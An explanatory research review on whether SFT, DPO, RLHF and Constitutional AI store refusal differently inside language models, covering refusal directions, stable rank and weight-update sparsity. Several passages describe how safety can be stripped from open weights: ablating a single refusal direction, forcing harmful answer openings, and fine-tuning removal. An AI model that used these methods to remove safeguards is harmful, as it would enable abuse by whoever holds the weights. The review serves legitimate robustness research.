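# Does the training method change how a learned value is stored inside a language model?

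## The training methods and what it means for a value to be stored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. During post-training, developers try to give the model something like values, so that it answers truthfully, avoids abuse and declines to help with serious harm. They can train it to imitate good answers, show it pairs of answers and make the better one more likely, or have it criticise and rewrite its own answers against written principles and train it on the results.

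All of these methods can produce a model that refuses harmful requests, but it is less clear whether they produce the same thing inside the network. Values are hard to measure, so researchers study dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to act in a certain way, and they have studied refusal most. The question is therefore whether the training method affects where refusal is stored in the network, what form it takes, and how easily someone can remove it.

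Tests of behaviour cannot show whether the training method changes how a value is stored, because two models that refuse equally often may differ greatly in how easily their refusal can be removed. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared four successive released versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose developers publish the intermediate stages of its training. The first version had learned only by imitating written answers. The other three had also learned from preferences, and the last two of those from reinforcement learning as well. All four refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. When Labunets removed a single direction from each version's internal activations, the imitation-only version lost much less of its refusal than the others did. The direction itself had hardly changed from one version to the next, which makes the gap harder to explain.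 The versions also differ in their data and in how much training they had received, so the comparison does not show that preference training made refusal fragile. It does show that a refusal rate doesn't measure how easily refusal can be removed, which matters wherever other people can get hold of the weights, whether through open release, theft or an insider.

### Inside a transformer

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each prompt while producing an answer. A learned disposition such as refusal must be stored in the weights, since nothing else persists between conversations, but it becomes visible only in the activations. A claim about where refusal is "located" can therefore refer to either the weights or the activations.

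For every token the network maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which in OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 entries. Each layer contains two kinds of component that act on it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at one position. Both take the current vector as input and add their output to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and leave out some details such as normalization:

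$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each component only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The same vector in the stream can result from one large contribution or many small ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the vector alone.

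Researchers often look for directions in this space that correspond to a concept. The refusal direction is the simplest kind, a difference between two averages:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $\mu$ is the mean activation over a set of prompts, at one layer and at a token position just before the answer begins.

### Learning by imitation

In supervised refusal tuning (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning), the data are prompts $x$ with written answers $y$. Where the prompt is harmful, the answer is a refusal. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

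$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer. The loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the written answer, given the tokens before it. Pretraining uses the same rule on ordinary text, so what SFT changes is the material.

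This loss doesn't refer to harm or to reasons. Each token in the opening words of a refusal counts as much as each token in the explanation that follows, and if most refusals in the data open with the same apology, the model is trained on that apology thousands of times. "What the training losses predict" covers measurements of how much this matters inside the network. The loss also has no term that lowers the probability of bad answers. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) shows the effect of this in OPT-350M, a small model trained only on the preferred answers from a public set of human preference judgments. The probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the preferred ones. The model had learned the general style of the dialogue, which the rejected answers shared.

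Reasoning-augmented SFT uses the same loss as ordinary SFT but longer target answers, which include reasoning about whether the request is safe before complying or refusing. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models this way, using reasoning generated by GPT-4o. Because a model predicts each token from the ones before it, a refusal at the end of such an answer can depend on the model's own reasoning as well as on the prompt.

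According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), supervised training can teach qualities such as safety by imitation if the data represent them well enough. However, it optimizes the likelihood of tokens, which is an indirect proxy for the quality of a whole response.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers. Each prompt $x$ has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and training makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$.

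The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually begin with SFT. They then have people compare pairs of the model's answers, and fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, a network that outputs a score, so that the difference in scores predicts the human choice:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally the language model generates answers of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to maximize

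$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes drift from a reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

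$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models. Let $\Delta_w$ be the log-probability of the preferred answer under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, and let $\Delta_l$ be the same difference for the rejected answer. The loss is then

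$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l)\big]$$

The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ordering is. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the bracket for a pair reaches 3, its weight is below 0.05 and the pair hardly changes the network. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one drops further.

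Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model as well, and folds imitation and comparison into one stage. Hong and colleagues define $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the model's probability for an answer averaged over its length (a geometric mean over tokens), and the odds as $P/(1-P)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

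Suppose the averaged probability is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and the penalty before weighting is $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22. If both answers were equally likely, the penalty would be 0.69. Hong and colleagues use a small weight $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 0.25, in their main experiments, so ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and only mildly pushes it away from the rejected one.

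Comparisons between methods depend on what training each model has already had. A DPO model has usually been through SFT, and whatever SFT put in place is still there unless DPO removed it. An ORPO model can start directly from the pretrained network and go through SFT and preference training in a single stage. Both methods are called "preference optimization", but a result for ORPO may not carry over to DPO.

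### Learning from self-critique

Constitutional AI is the best-known form of self-critique training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed it in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. It has a supervised phase and a reinforcement learning phase, which work quite differently.

In the supervised phase, the researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful content, and it often complied. They then told it to criticise its answer using a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones, using SFT with the loss given above. The critiques were used only to produce the rewrites.

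In the reinforcement learning phase, the resulting model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives both answers, a principle, and a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the preference label. Bai and colleagues combined about 183,000 of these labels with 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined data, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Once the labels exist, the procedure is the same as RLHF.

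Self-critique training has no loss function of its own. It is SFT followed by preference optimization, on data that a model produced with written principles as a guide, so if it stores a disposition differently, the cause must lie in that data. One plausible cause is that the refusals vary more in wording. Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave canned replies to sensitive questions, which Bai and colleagues traced to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive answers. The constitutional version was meant to engage with the request and explain its objection, which should produce more varied refusals. However, they may not always be more varied, since overtrained versions fell back on boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The evidence on what self-critique does inside a network is also indirect (see "Indirect evidence on self-critique training").

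### Four senses of "localized"

Papers on refusal often describe it as localized, concentrated or shallow. These words can refer to a count of any of four things, each with its own test.

- Few weights changed. Researchers subtract the weights before training from the weights after it and look at how large the changes are and which matrices they fall in. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, did this for several safety-training methods and found small changes to MLP weights in all of them.
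- Few components responsible. The components are attention heads, MLP blocks or single neurons, and the usual test is activation patching: run the model on a harmful and a harmless prompt, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and other work that attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons.
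- Few layers responsible. Here researchers patch the whole residual stream at one depth. This is a separate count, because 50 heads could all sit in two layers or be scattered over thirty.
- Few activation directions needed. The test is directional ablation, which subtracts from the activations whatever part of them lies along one direction, and then measures how much refusal is left.

For directions there is also a summary number that requires no intervention. Stack the activation differences for many harmful prompts as the rows of a matrix $M$. Its stable rank is

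$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

the sum of all squared entries divided by the square of the largest singular value, which measures the strength of the single strongest direction. A hundred identical rows have a stable rank of 1. A hundred rows of equal length, all at right angles to one another, have a stable rank of 100.

A disposition can be localized in one of these senses and distributed in another. Suppose a model has ten layers, each of which adds one unit along the same direction when a prompt is harmful, and the model refuses whenever the total reaches six. Switching off any one layer leaves nine units, so the model still refuses. A researcher who tests the layers one at a time will find that no single layer is necessary and conclude that refusal is distributed. Removing the shared direction, however, brings the total to zero and stops the refusals, so refusal in this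 model is spread across all the layers but lies along one direction.

In a second hypothetical model, a single MLP block produces all refusals but writes along ten perpendicular directions, one for each kind of harmful request. Switching off that block eliminates refusal. The refusal direction, computed over an even mix of requests, is the average of the ten, and removing it leaves nine tenths of the block's output along each request's own direction. This model would look robust under directional ablation and very fragile under patching.

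Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction whose removal largely disabled refusal. Adding the same direction on harmless prompts produced refusals. To reproduce the removal by editing weights, they had to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, at every layer. Finding one direction therefore reveals very little about which weights or layers produce refusal. The result held both for models aligned by fine-tuning alone (the Qwen and Yi families) and for models aligned by preference optimization (Gemma and Llama). This counts against the claim that one of the two methods keeps refusal from depending on a single direction, but the families differ in so many other ways that the result cannot rule out a difference of degree.

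*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing ability and unclear requests, and found that these directions were geometrically distinct. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

Two further tests measure the presence of information and the durability of a disposition, rather than location. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property such as harmfulness from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The bluntest test is to train the model further on other data and see how much refusal survives. The loss of a disposition in this way, called fine-tuning removal, measures durability directly.

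### Why refusal stands in for a value

Most of the evidence on storage concerns refusal because few other dispositions are as convenient to study. Most chat models refuse some requests, a reader or a classifier can score refusal as present or absent, and harmful and harmless prompts provide the contrast needed to find directions and to do patching.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a value more broadly, as a model's average probability of supporting, opposing or staying neutral on a topic. It measured this with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. By that measure, SFT caused most of the change, and did so quickly. One Llama model with 3 billion parameters became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration within the first tenth of its SFT run. Training on standard preference data then changed little, because the preferred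 and rejected answers mostly took the same stance. With pairs built to have opposing stances, different preference algorithms did produce different values from the same data. These results give some reason to expect the method to matter, but they cover only what models say and don't show where in the network the difference lies.

Inside the network, refusing a request is separable even from recognising that it is harmful. *HARC* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they diverge most in the late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The activations that distinguish moral from neutral content formed during pretraining and persisted through post-training, while the refusal direction formed largely during post-training, with only a weak precursor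 in the pretrained model. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left the model's score on moral judgment almost unchanged, at 0.73 against 0.75. By patching between matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson estimated that about three-quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral representations.

On this evidence, removing refusal from OLMo-3 removes a response to perceived harm, but not the model's grasp of right and wrong. The detailed causal test covered only that model, with 42 pairs of requests. In a smaller cross-check, Llama's refusals did draw on broad moral content, so how far findings about refusal apply to a model's other values may depend on the model family.

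## What the training losses predict

The losses for imitation and comparison are simple enough to differentiate by hand, so we can predict how each should shape refusal before measuring anything. Labunets did this for supervised refusal tuning, starting from the first token of the refusal. The argument implies that the wording of the training data affects how many directions refusal occupies. With some care, we can extend it to DPO and self-critique data.

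### The push from one refusal token

Let $h$ be the last-layer activation at the position where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. The unembedding matrix contains one output vector $u_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the score of a token is the dot product $u_k \cdot h$, plus a constant that does not matter here. If the written refusal begins with token $r$, the SFT loss on that token is

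$$-\log p_r = -\,u_r \cdot h + \log \sum_k e^{u_k \cdot h}$$

The first term has the derivative $-u_r$ with respect to $h$. The derivative of the second is an average of all the output vectors, each weighted by the probability $p_k$ that the model currently gives to its token. Together they give

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \sum_k p_k u_k - u_r$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards the output vector of the refusal token and away from the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities. Suppose a helpful-only model, given a harmful prompt, assigns probability 0.8 to "Sure", 0.1 to "I" and 0.1 to "The", and the written refusal opens with "I". The push is then $0.9\,u_{\text{I}} - 0.8\,u_{\text{Sure}} - 0.1\,u_{\text{The}}$. The topic of the prompt affects this push only through the model's predictions.

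Suppose the training set covers fraud, poisons and stalking, and every refusal in it opens with "I'm sorry". Every push then includes the vector $u_{\text{I}}$. If the model also tends to open its compliant answers in one way, the pushes share the part the model moves away from as well, so they point in nearly the same direction. Labunets uses this to explain why a single direction can control refusals on unrelated subjects.

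There is a complication, because training adjusts weights and cannot move activations directly. To a first approximation, a small step of size $\eta$ on one example changes its activation by

$$\eta\, J J^\top \Big(u_r - \sum_k p_k u_k\Big)$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights. The factor $JJ^\top$ differs from prompt to prompt and can stretch or rotate the push, so pushes that line up need not produce activation changes that do. Whether the pattern carries over is an empirical matter.

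### Counting the openings

The stable rank defined earlier turns "nearly line up" into a number. Write the target tokens of $N$ refusals as a matrix $E$ with one row per refusal, which has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The squared entries add up to $N$. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are perpendicular to one another, and the squared length of each is the number of refusals that begin with its token. The largest singular value squared is therefore the largest of these counts, and

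$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $c_k$ is the count of token $k$ and $f_k$ its share of the refusals. This is Labunets's lemma: the stable rank of the targets is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token.

If 90 of 100 refusals share an opening, the stable rank is 100/90, or about 1.1. It stays at 1.1 even if the other ten all begin differently, so adding a few unusual refusals to a uniform set barely raises the stable rank. Four equally common openings give a stable rank of 4. The lemma counts tokens, and "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I won't" all begin with "I", so a data set could look varied to a reader and still have a stable rank close to 1.

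The gradient at the last layer also contains the prediction term and the output vectors, either of which could flatten the differences between targets. To reach earlier layers, the gradient passes back through more of the network. Labunets shows that if the same linear map carried the gradient from one layer to another for every prompt, the stable rank could change between them by at most a factor of the square of the map's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. This bound is too loose to be of much use. A map fitted to OLMo-2's gradients from the last layer to a middle one had a condition number of about 15 on the 20 directions it used, which would allow a more than 200-fold change. The measured change averaged 2.3-fold across nine sets of targets and was always an increase, so the middle layers preserved and even amplified the effect of varied openings.

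### Tests on OLMo-2 1B

The experiments test whether training on refusals moves activations along the refusal direction, whether varied openings raise the stable rank, and whether a higher stable rank makes refusal harder to remove.

Labunets took one training step on a single example, recorded how the activations moved, restored the weights and repeated this for 60 prompts from each of seven sets. Training on refusals moved the activations, on average, along the refusal direction. Training on compliant answers or on random English words moved them the opposite way. The result for random words fits the formula, because a model that already refuses gives the refusal token a high probability, so training it towards any other token also pushes it away from the refusal token.

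The changes and the refusal activations also had similar stable ranks, between about 1 and 3 out of a possible 60. Their directions matched less closely. At a middle layer, the main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, which is well below a perfect match but far above the 0.02 or so expected for two random directions in 2,048 dimensions. After the averages were subtracted, the remaining directions overlapped only partly. At the last layer, refusals produced more overlap than either control in every prompt set. At the middle layer, the overlap was lower and depended more on the prompt set than on whether the target was a refusal. The first token of a refusal therefore explains the main direction fairly well but the rest of the geometry much less well.

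Two further tests left the model's weights unchanged. In the first, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 openings, and the stable rank of the gradients in the middle and late layers rose with the size of the pool. The second test kept the original data and selected subsets of 80 prompts whose written refusals had more or fewer different openings. Subsets with more openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then reduced the model's refusals slightly less. This second result is weaker than it sounds because the subsets contain different prompts, and those with more varied openings may also have more varied requests. The model's own refusals were also much less varied than the written ones.

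The most direct test varied the training. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, used about equally often, which gave the targets stable ranks from 1 to about 13. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. Training with more first tokens produced refusal activations of higher stable rank, and directional ablation removed less refusal. Over the whole of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and 37.5 with 16.

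These results support the mechanism in one model with a billion parameters, tested with small sets of English prompts and one kind of intervention. The drop was largest when refusal first became frequent and shrank with further training. The copies took different numbers of steps to reach the matching point, so timing may explain some of the difference between them. The copies started from a model that had already been through refusal training, so the results don't show what varied openings would do if refusal were trained from scratch.

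The largest gap is that Labunets removed only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusal over four directions, removing all four might work as well as removing one did before, though it might harm the model's other abilities more. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Shallow safety alignment

The derivation ignores everything after the first token of the answer. This omission is less serious than it would be if safety training changed the whole answer evenly, because there is good evidence that the change is concentrated in the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions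 for the next token, which is zero when the predictions are identical. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They called this shallow safety alignment. "Shallow" here refers to positions in the output, not to layer depth, so it is separate from the four senses of "localized" set out earlier.

Their models' responses also had very uniform openings. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. All of these openings start with "I", so by the lemma the first tokens of each model's refusals have a stable rank of at most about 1.04. These figures describe the models' outputs, but they suggest that the training data may also have had little variety.

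A few opening words are enough to produce a refusal because pretraining has already taught the model how refusals continue. Qi and colleagues started the pretrained Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. The same words cut the rate for pretrained Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such an opening likely. When they forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin with part of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases. Further training on examples that start harmfully and then return to a refusal brought that rate below 5%, and it extended the model's divergence from its pretrained version to later tokens.

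Later papers have tried to explain why training's effect stops so early in the answer, and their explanations differ by loss. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, analysed SFT and DPO. Once a refusal is under way, the pretrained model already gives the next tokens a high probability, so they produce little gradient. They proved that both losses then concentrate on the early positions, assuming that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to roughly 0.5. Under SFT, the size of the gradient on a target token's score is one minus the token's probability, so a token at 0.5 still receives half the maximum gradient. The measurements therefore support a decline in the gradient along the answer, but not the near-disappearance in the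 theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the concentration to features that SFT, RLHF and DPO share, chiefly that early tokens influence every later prediction.

For reinforcement learning the cause is the reward. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considered training that minimizes the expected harm of a finished answer, with the usual KL penalty. Let $H_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is

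$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(H_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A position contributes only as far as the choice of token there changes how harmful the answer is likely to be. If the model has written "I can't help with that" and will finish harmlessly whichever word comes next, $H_t$ is constant, the covariance is zero, and the position contributes nothing. Young calls the point after which the choice of token no longer affects the expected harm the harm horizon, and concludes that better optimization of the same objective would not make alignment deeper. However, the model uses the same weights at every position, so training on early tokens can still change the model's behavior on later ones as a side effect.

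The two analyses predict the same concentration on early tokens for SFT, DPO and RLHF. Young also counts Constitutional AI among the methods covered, which is right for its reinforcement learning phase but not for the earlier supervised phase. The preference data may add to the effect. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the signal distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones is often in the early tokens.

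Researchers still describe current models as shallow in this sense, but the goal has shifted somewhat. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is an incomplete target, because a model should be able to return to refusing at any point in an answer. A model may also represent harm at points where its output does not reflect it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted, partway through an answer, the marker tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer got longer, so shallow behaviour is poor evidence that the network has stopped representing harm.

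### The same calculation for DPO

Labunets derived the first-token argument only for supervised training. The extension to DPO below is an inference, not a published result, except for its first step. Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived that step in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) while studying why DPO can make preferred answers less likely.

Take one prompt with a preferred refusal that begins with token $r$ and a rejected, compliant answer that begins with token $c$. Before either answer starts, the model has seen only the prompt, so the activation $h$ and the predictions $p_k$ are the same for both. DPO raises the log-probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, which gives a push on $h$ of

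$$\beta s \Big[\Big(u_r - \sum_k p_k u_k\Big) - \Big(u_c - \sum_k p_k u_k\Big)\Big] = \beta s\,(u_r - u_c)$$

Here $s$ is the pair's weight in the DPO update, and it starts at 0.5. The prediction term cancels, leaving the refusal token's vector minus the compliance token's vector. This cancellation holds only while the two answers are identical, because after they diverge the model is conditioning on different text. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives a gradient in which each later token of the preferred answer receives the SFT push multiplied by $\beta s$, and each later token of the rejected answer receives the reverse.

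At the start of refusal training, DPO and SFT push the model in almost the same direction, because training a model that is about to comply to imitate a refusal also moves it away from compliance. In the earlier example, the SFT push was $0.9\,u_{\text{I}} - 0.8\,u_{\text{Sure}} - 0.1\,u_{\text{The}}$. The DPO push is proportional to $u_{\text{I}} - u_{\text{Sure}}$ when the preferred response opens with "I" and the rejected one with "Sure".

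The two losses start to differ later in training. Once the model gives "I" a probability of 0.99, SFT pushes that token's score with a strength of only 0.01. If DPO starts from that model with $\beta = 0.1$, its initial push has a strength of 0.05, because the weight depends on the change from the reference model and not on how likely the refusal already is. DPO should therefore keep strengthening an axis that SFT has almost stopped changing. This would fit the released OLMo-2 versions, whose refusal was easier to ablate after preference training, though that comparison can't test the prediction. The two methods also use different learning rates, so the formula predicts the direction of the push better than its total effect.

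Whether DPO spreads refusal over more directions than SFT depends on how both the refusals and the compliant answers begin. Suppose the refusals have $n$ equally common first tokens and the compliant answers have $k$, with no token in common and random pairing. The stable rank of the differences between target tokens is then $2nk/(n+k)$. With one refusal opening and four compliant ones, it is 1.6, and it stays below 2 however varied the compliant answers are. With four refusal openings and one compliant one, it is also 1.6, so rejected answers that all begin with "Sure" would cancel much of the benefit of varied refusals. With four of each, it is 4. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes the related point that the formula implies no common direction across examples when the pairs of tokens vary. The formula gives no general reason to expect DPO to store refusal along fewer or more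 directions than SFT.

If both answers begin with the same token, the two vectors cancel and the first token contributes nothing. The signal then comes from where the answers diverge, which may have little to do with refusing. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" presumably removes much of what they share, including the negation.

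They found a similar effect in full answers when they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse more. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and rejected answers were refusals. Training only on the pairs whose answers had the most distinct internal representations prevented the drop. The pairs therefore matter at least as much as the loss, and a comparison of SFT with DPO is hard to interpret unless it describes the rejected answers.

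### What varied wording should do

The same formulas apply to self-critique training. If the rewritten answers in its supervised phase open in more varied ways than human-written refusals, the targets have a higher stable rank, and refusal should be harder to remove by ablating a single direction. If most of them open with "I", the lemma predicts no advantage, even if the explanations that follow are thoughtful. This prediction rests only on the lemma, but it would be easy to check by counting the first tokens in a set of self-critique data. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model writes its own answers, so any variety in the earlier data survives only if the reward doesn't favour one stock opening.

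Reasoning-augmented SFT differs because every answer may begin with the same reasoning step, whether or not the request is harmful. The first token then carries no information about refusal, and the choice has to come later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request explicitly before a decision token that determines what follows. This model's divergence from the unaligned model was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The divergence is no longer concentrated in the opening words, but it may still be concentrated around the decision token. If every refusal passes through that same token, the argument about identical openings applies there too.

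## Which weights each method changes

We can predict from the losses how training pushes a model's activations, but training can only move them by changing the weights. Comparisons of the weights before and after training show a large difference between SFT and preference training, but much of that difference may come from how far the weights moved rather than from which loss was used.

### Sparse updates after preference training

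In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models with the models they came from. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference methods, including DPO and ORPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

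Preference training seems to change weights throughout the network, even though it leaves most of them the same. The DPO version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, differs from its SFT version in about 1.5 billion weights, or 18.6% of the total. Mukherjee and colleagues examined one model trained with DPO and one trained with reinforcement learning, and found that nearly all layers had changed to a similar extent, as had the attention and MLP matrices within them. Only the layer normalization parameters, which rescale the vectors passing through the network, had hardly changed.

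Preference training changed a minority of the weights, but the changes were not confined to a few layers or a few directions. Subtracting the old version of a weight matrix from the new one gives an update matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which the update can alter the matrix's output. In four models trained with DPO or related methods, the average rank was over 99% of the maximum.

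The result on rank is weaker than it sounds, because an almost full-rank update can still be much more concentrated than random noise. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared updates with random matrices of the same shape. When rank was measured by counting directions, an SFT update to a small Qwen model reached 97% of full rank and noise reached 99.6%, so almost anything looks full rank by that measure. Stable rank, which depends on the strongest direction, was 9.7% of the maximum for the SFT update, 5.3% for a DPO update and 43.6% for noise. Both updates had a few strong directions and many weak ones, though in the SFT update the weak directions together made up most of the change.

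### Learning rates, rounding and on-policy data

Many released models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. The gaps between the numbers it can store are wider for larger numbers. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight that starts at a stored value has to move about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different one. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Tulu 3 8B's developers used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, so the weight would need about 12 steps in the same direction to reach a different stored value during SFT and about 120 during DPO.

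Direct measurements support this explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models on maths problems with reinforcement learning. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the weights in another model changed per step. The standard training setup also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small steps accumulate until the bfloat16 value can change. A short run at a low learning rate may end before that happens.

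In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of released models with a test that accounts for rounding. Reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT 0.6% to 18.8%, so the gap in the stored weights is real. But most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminated it.

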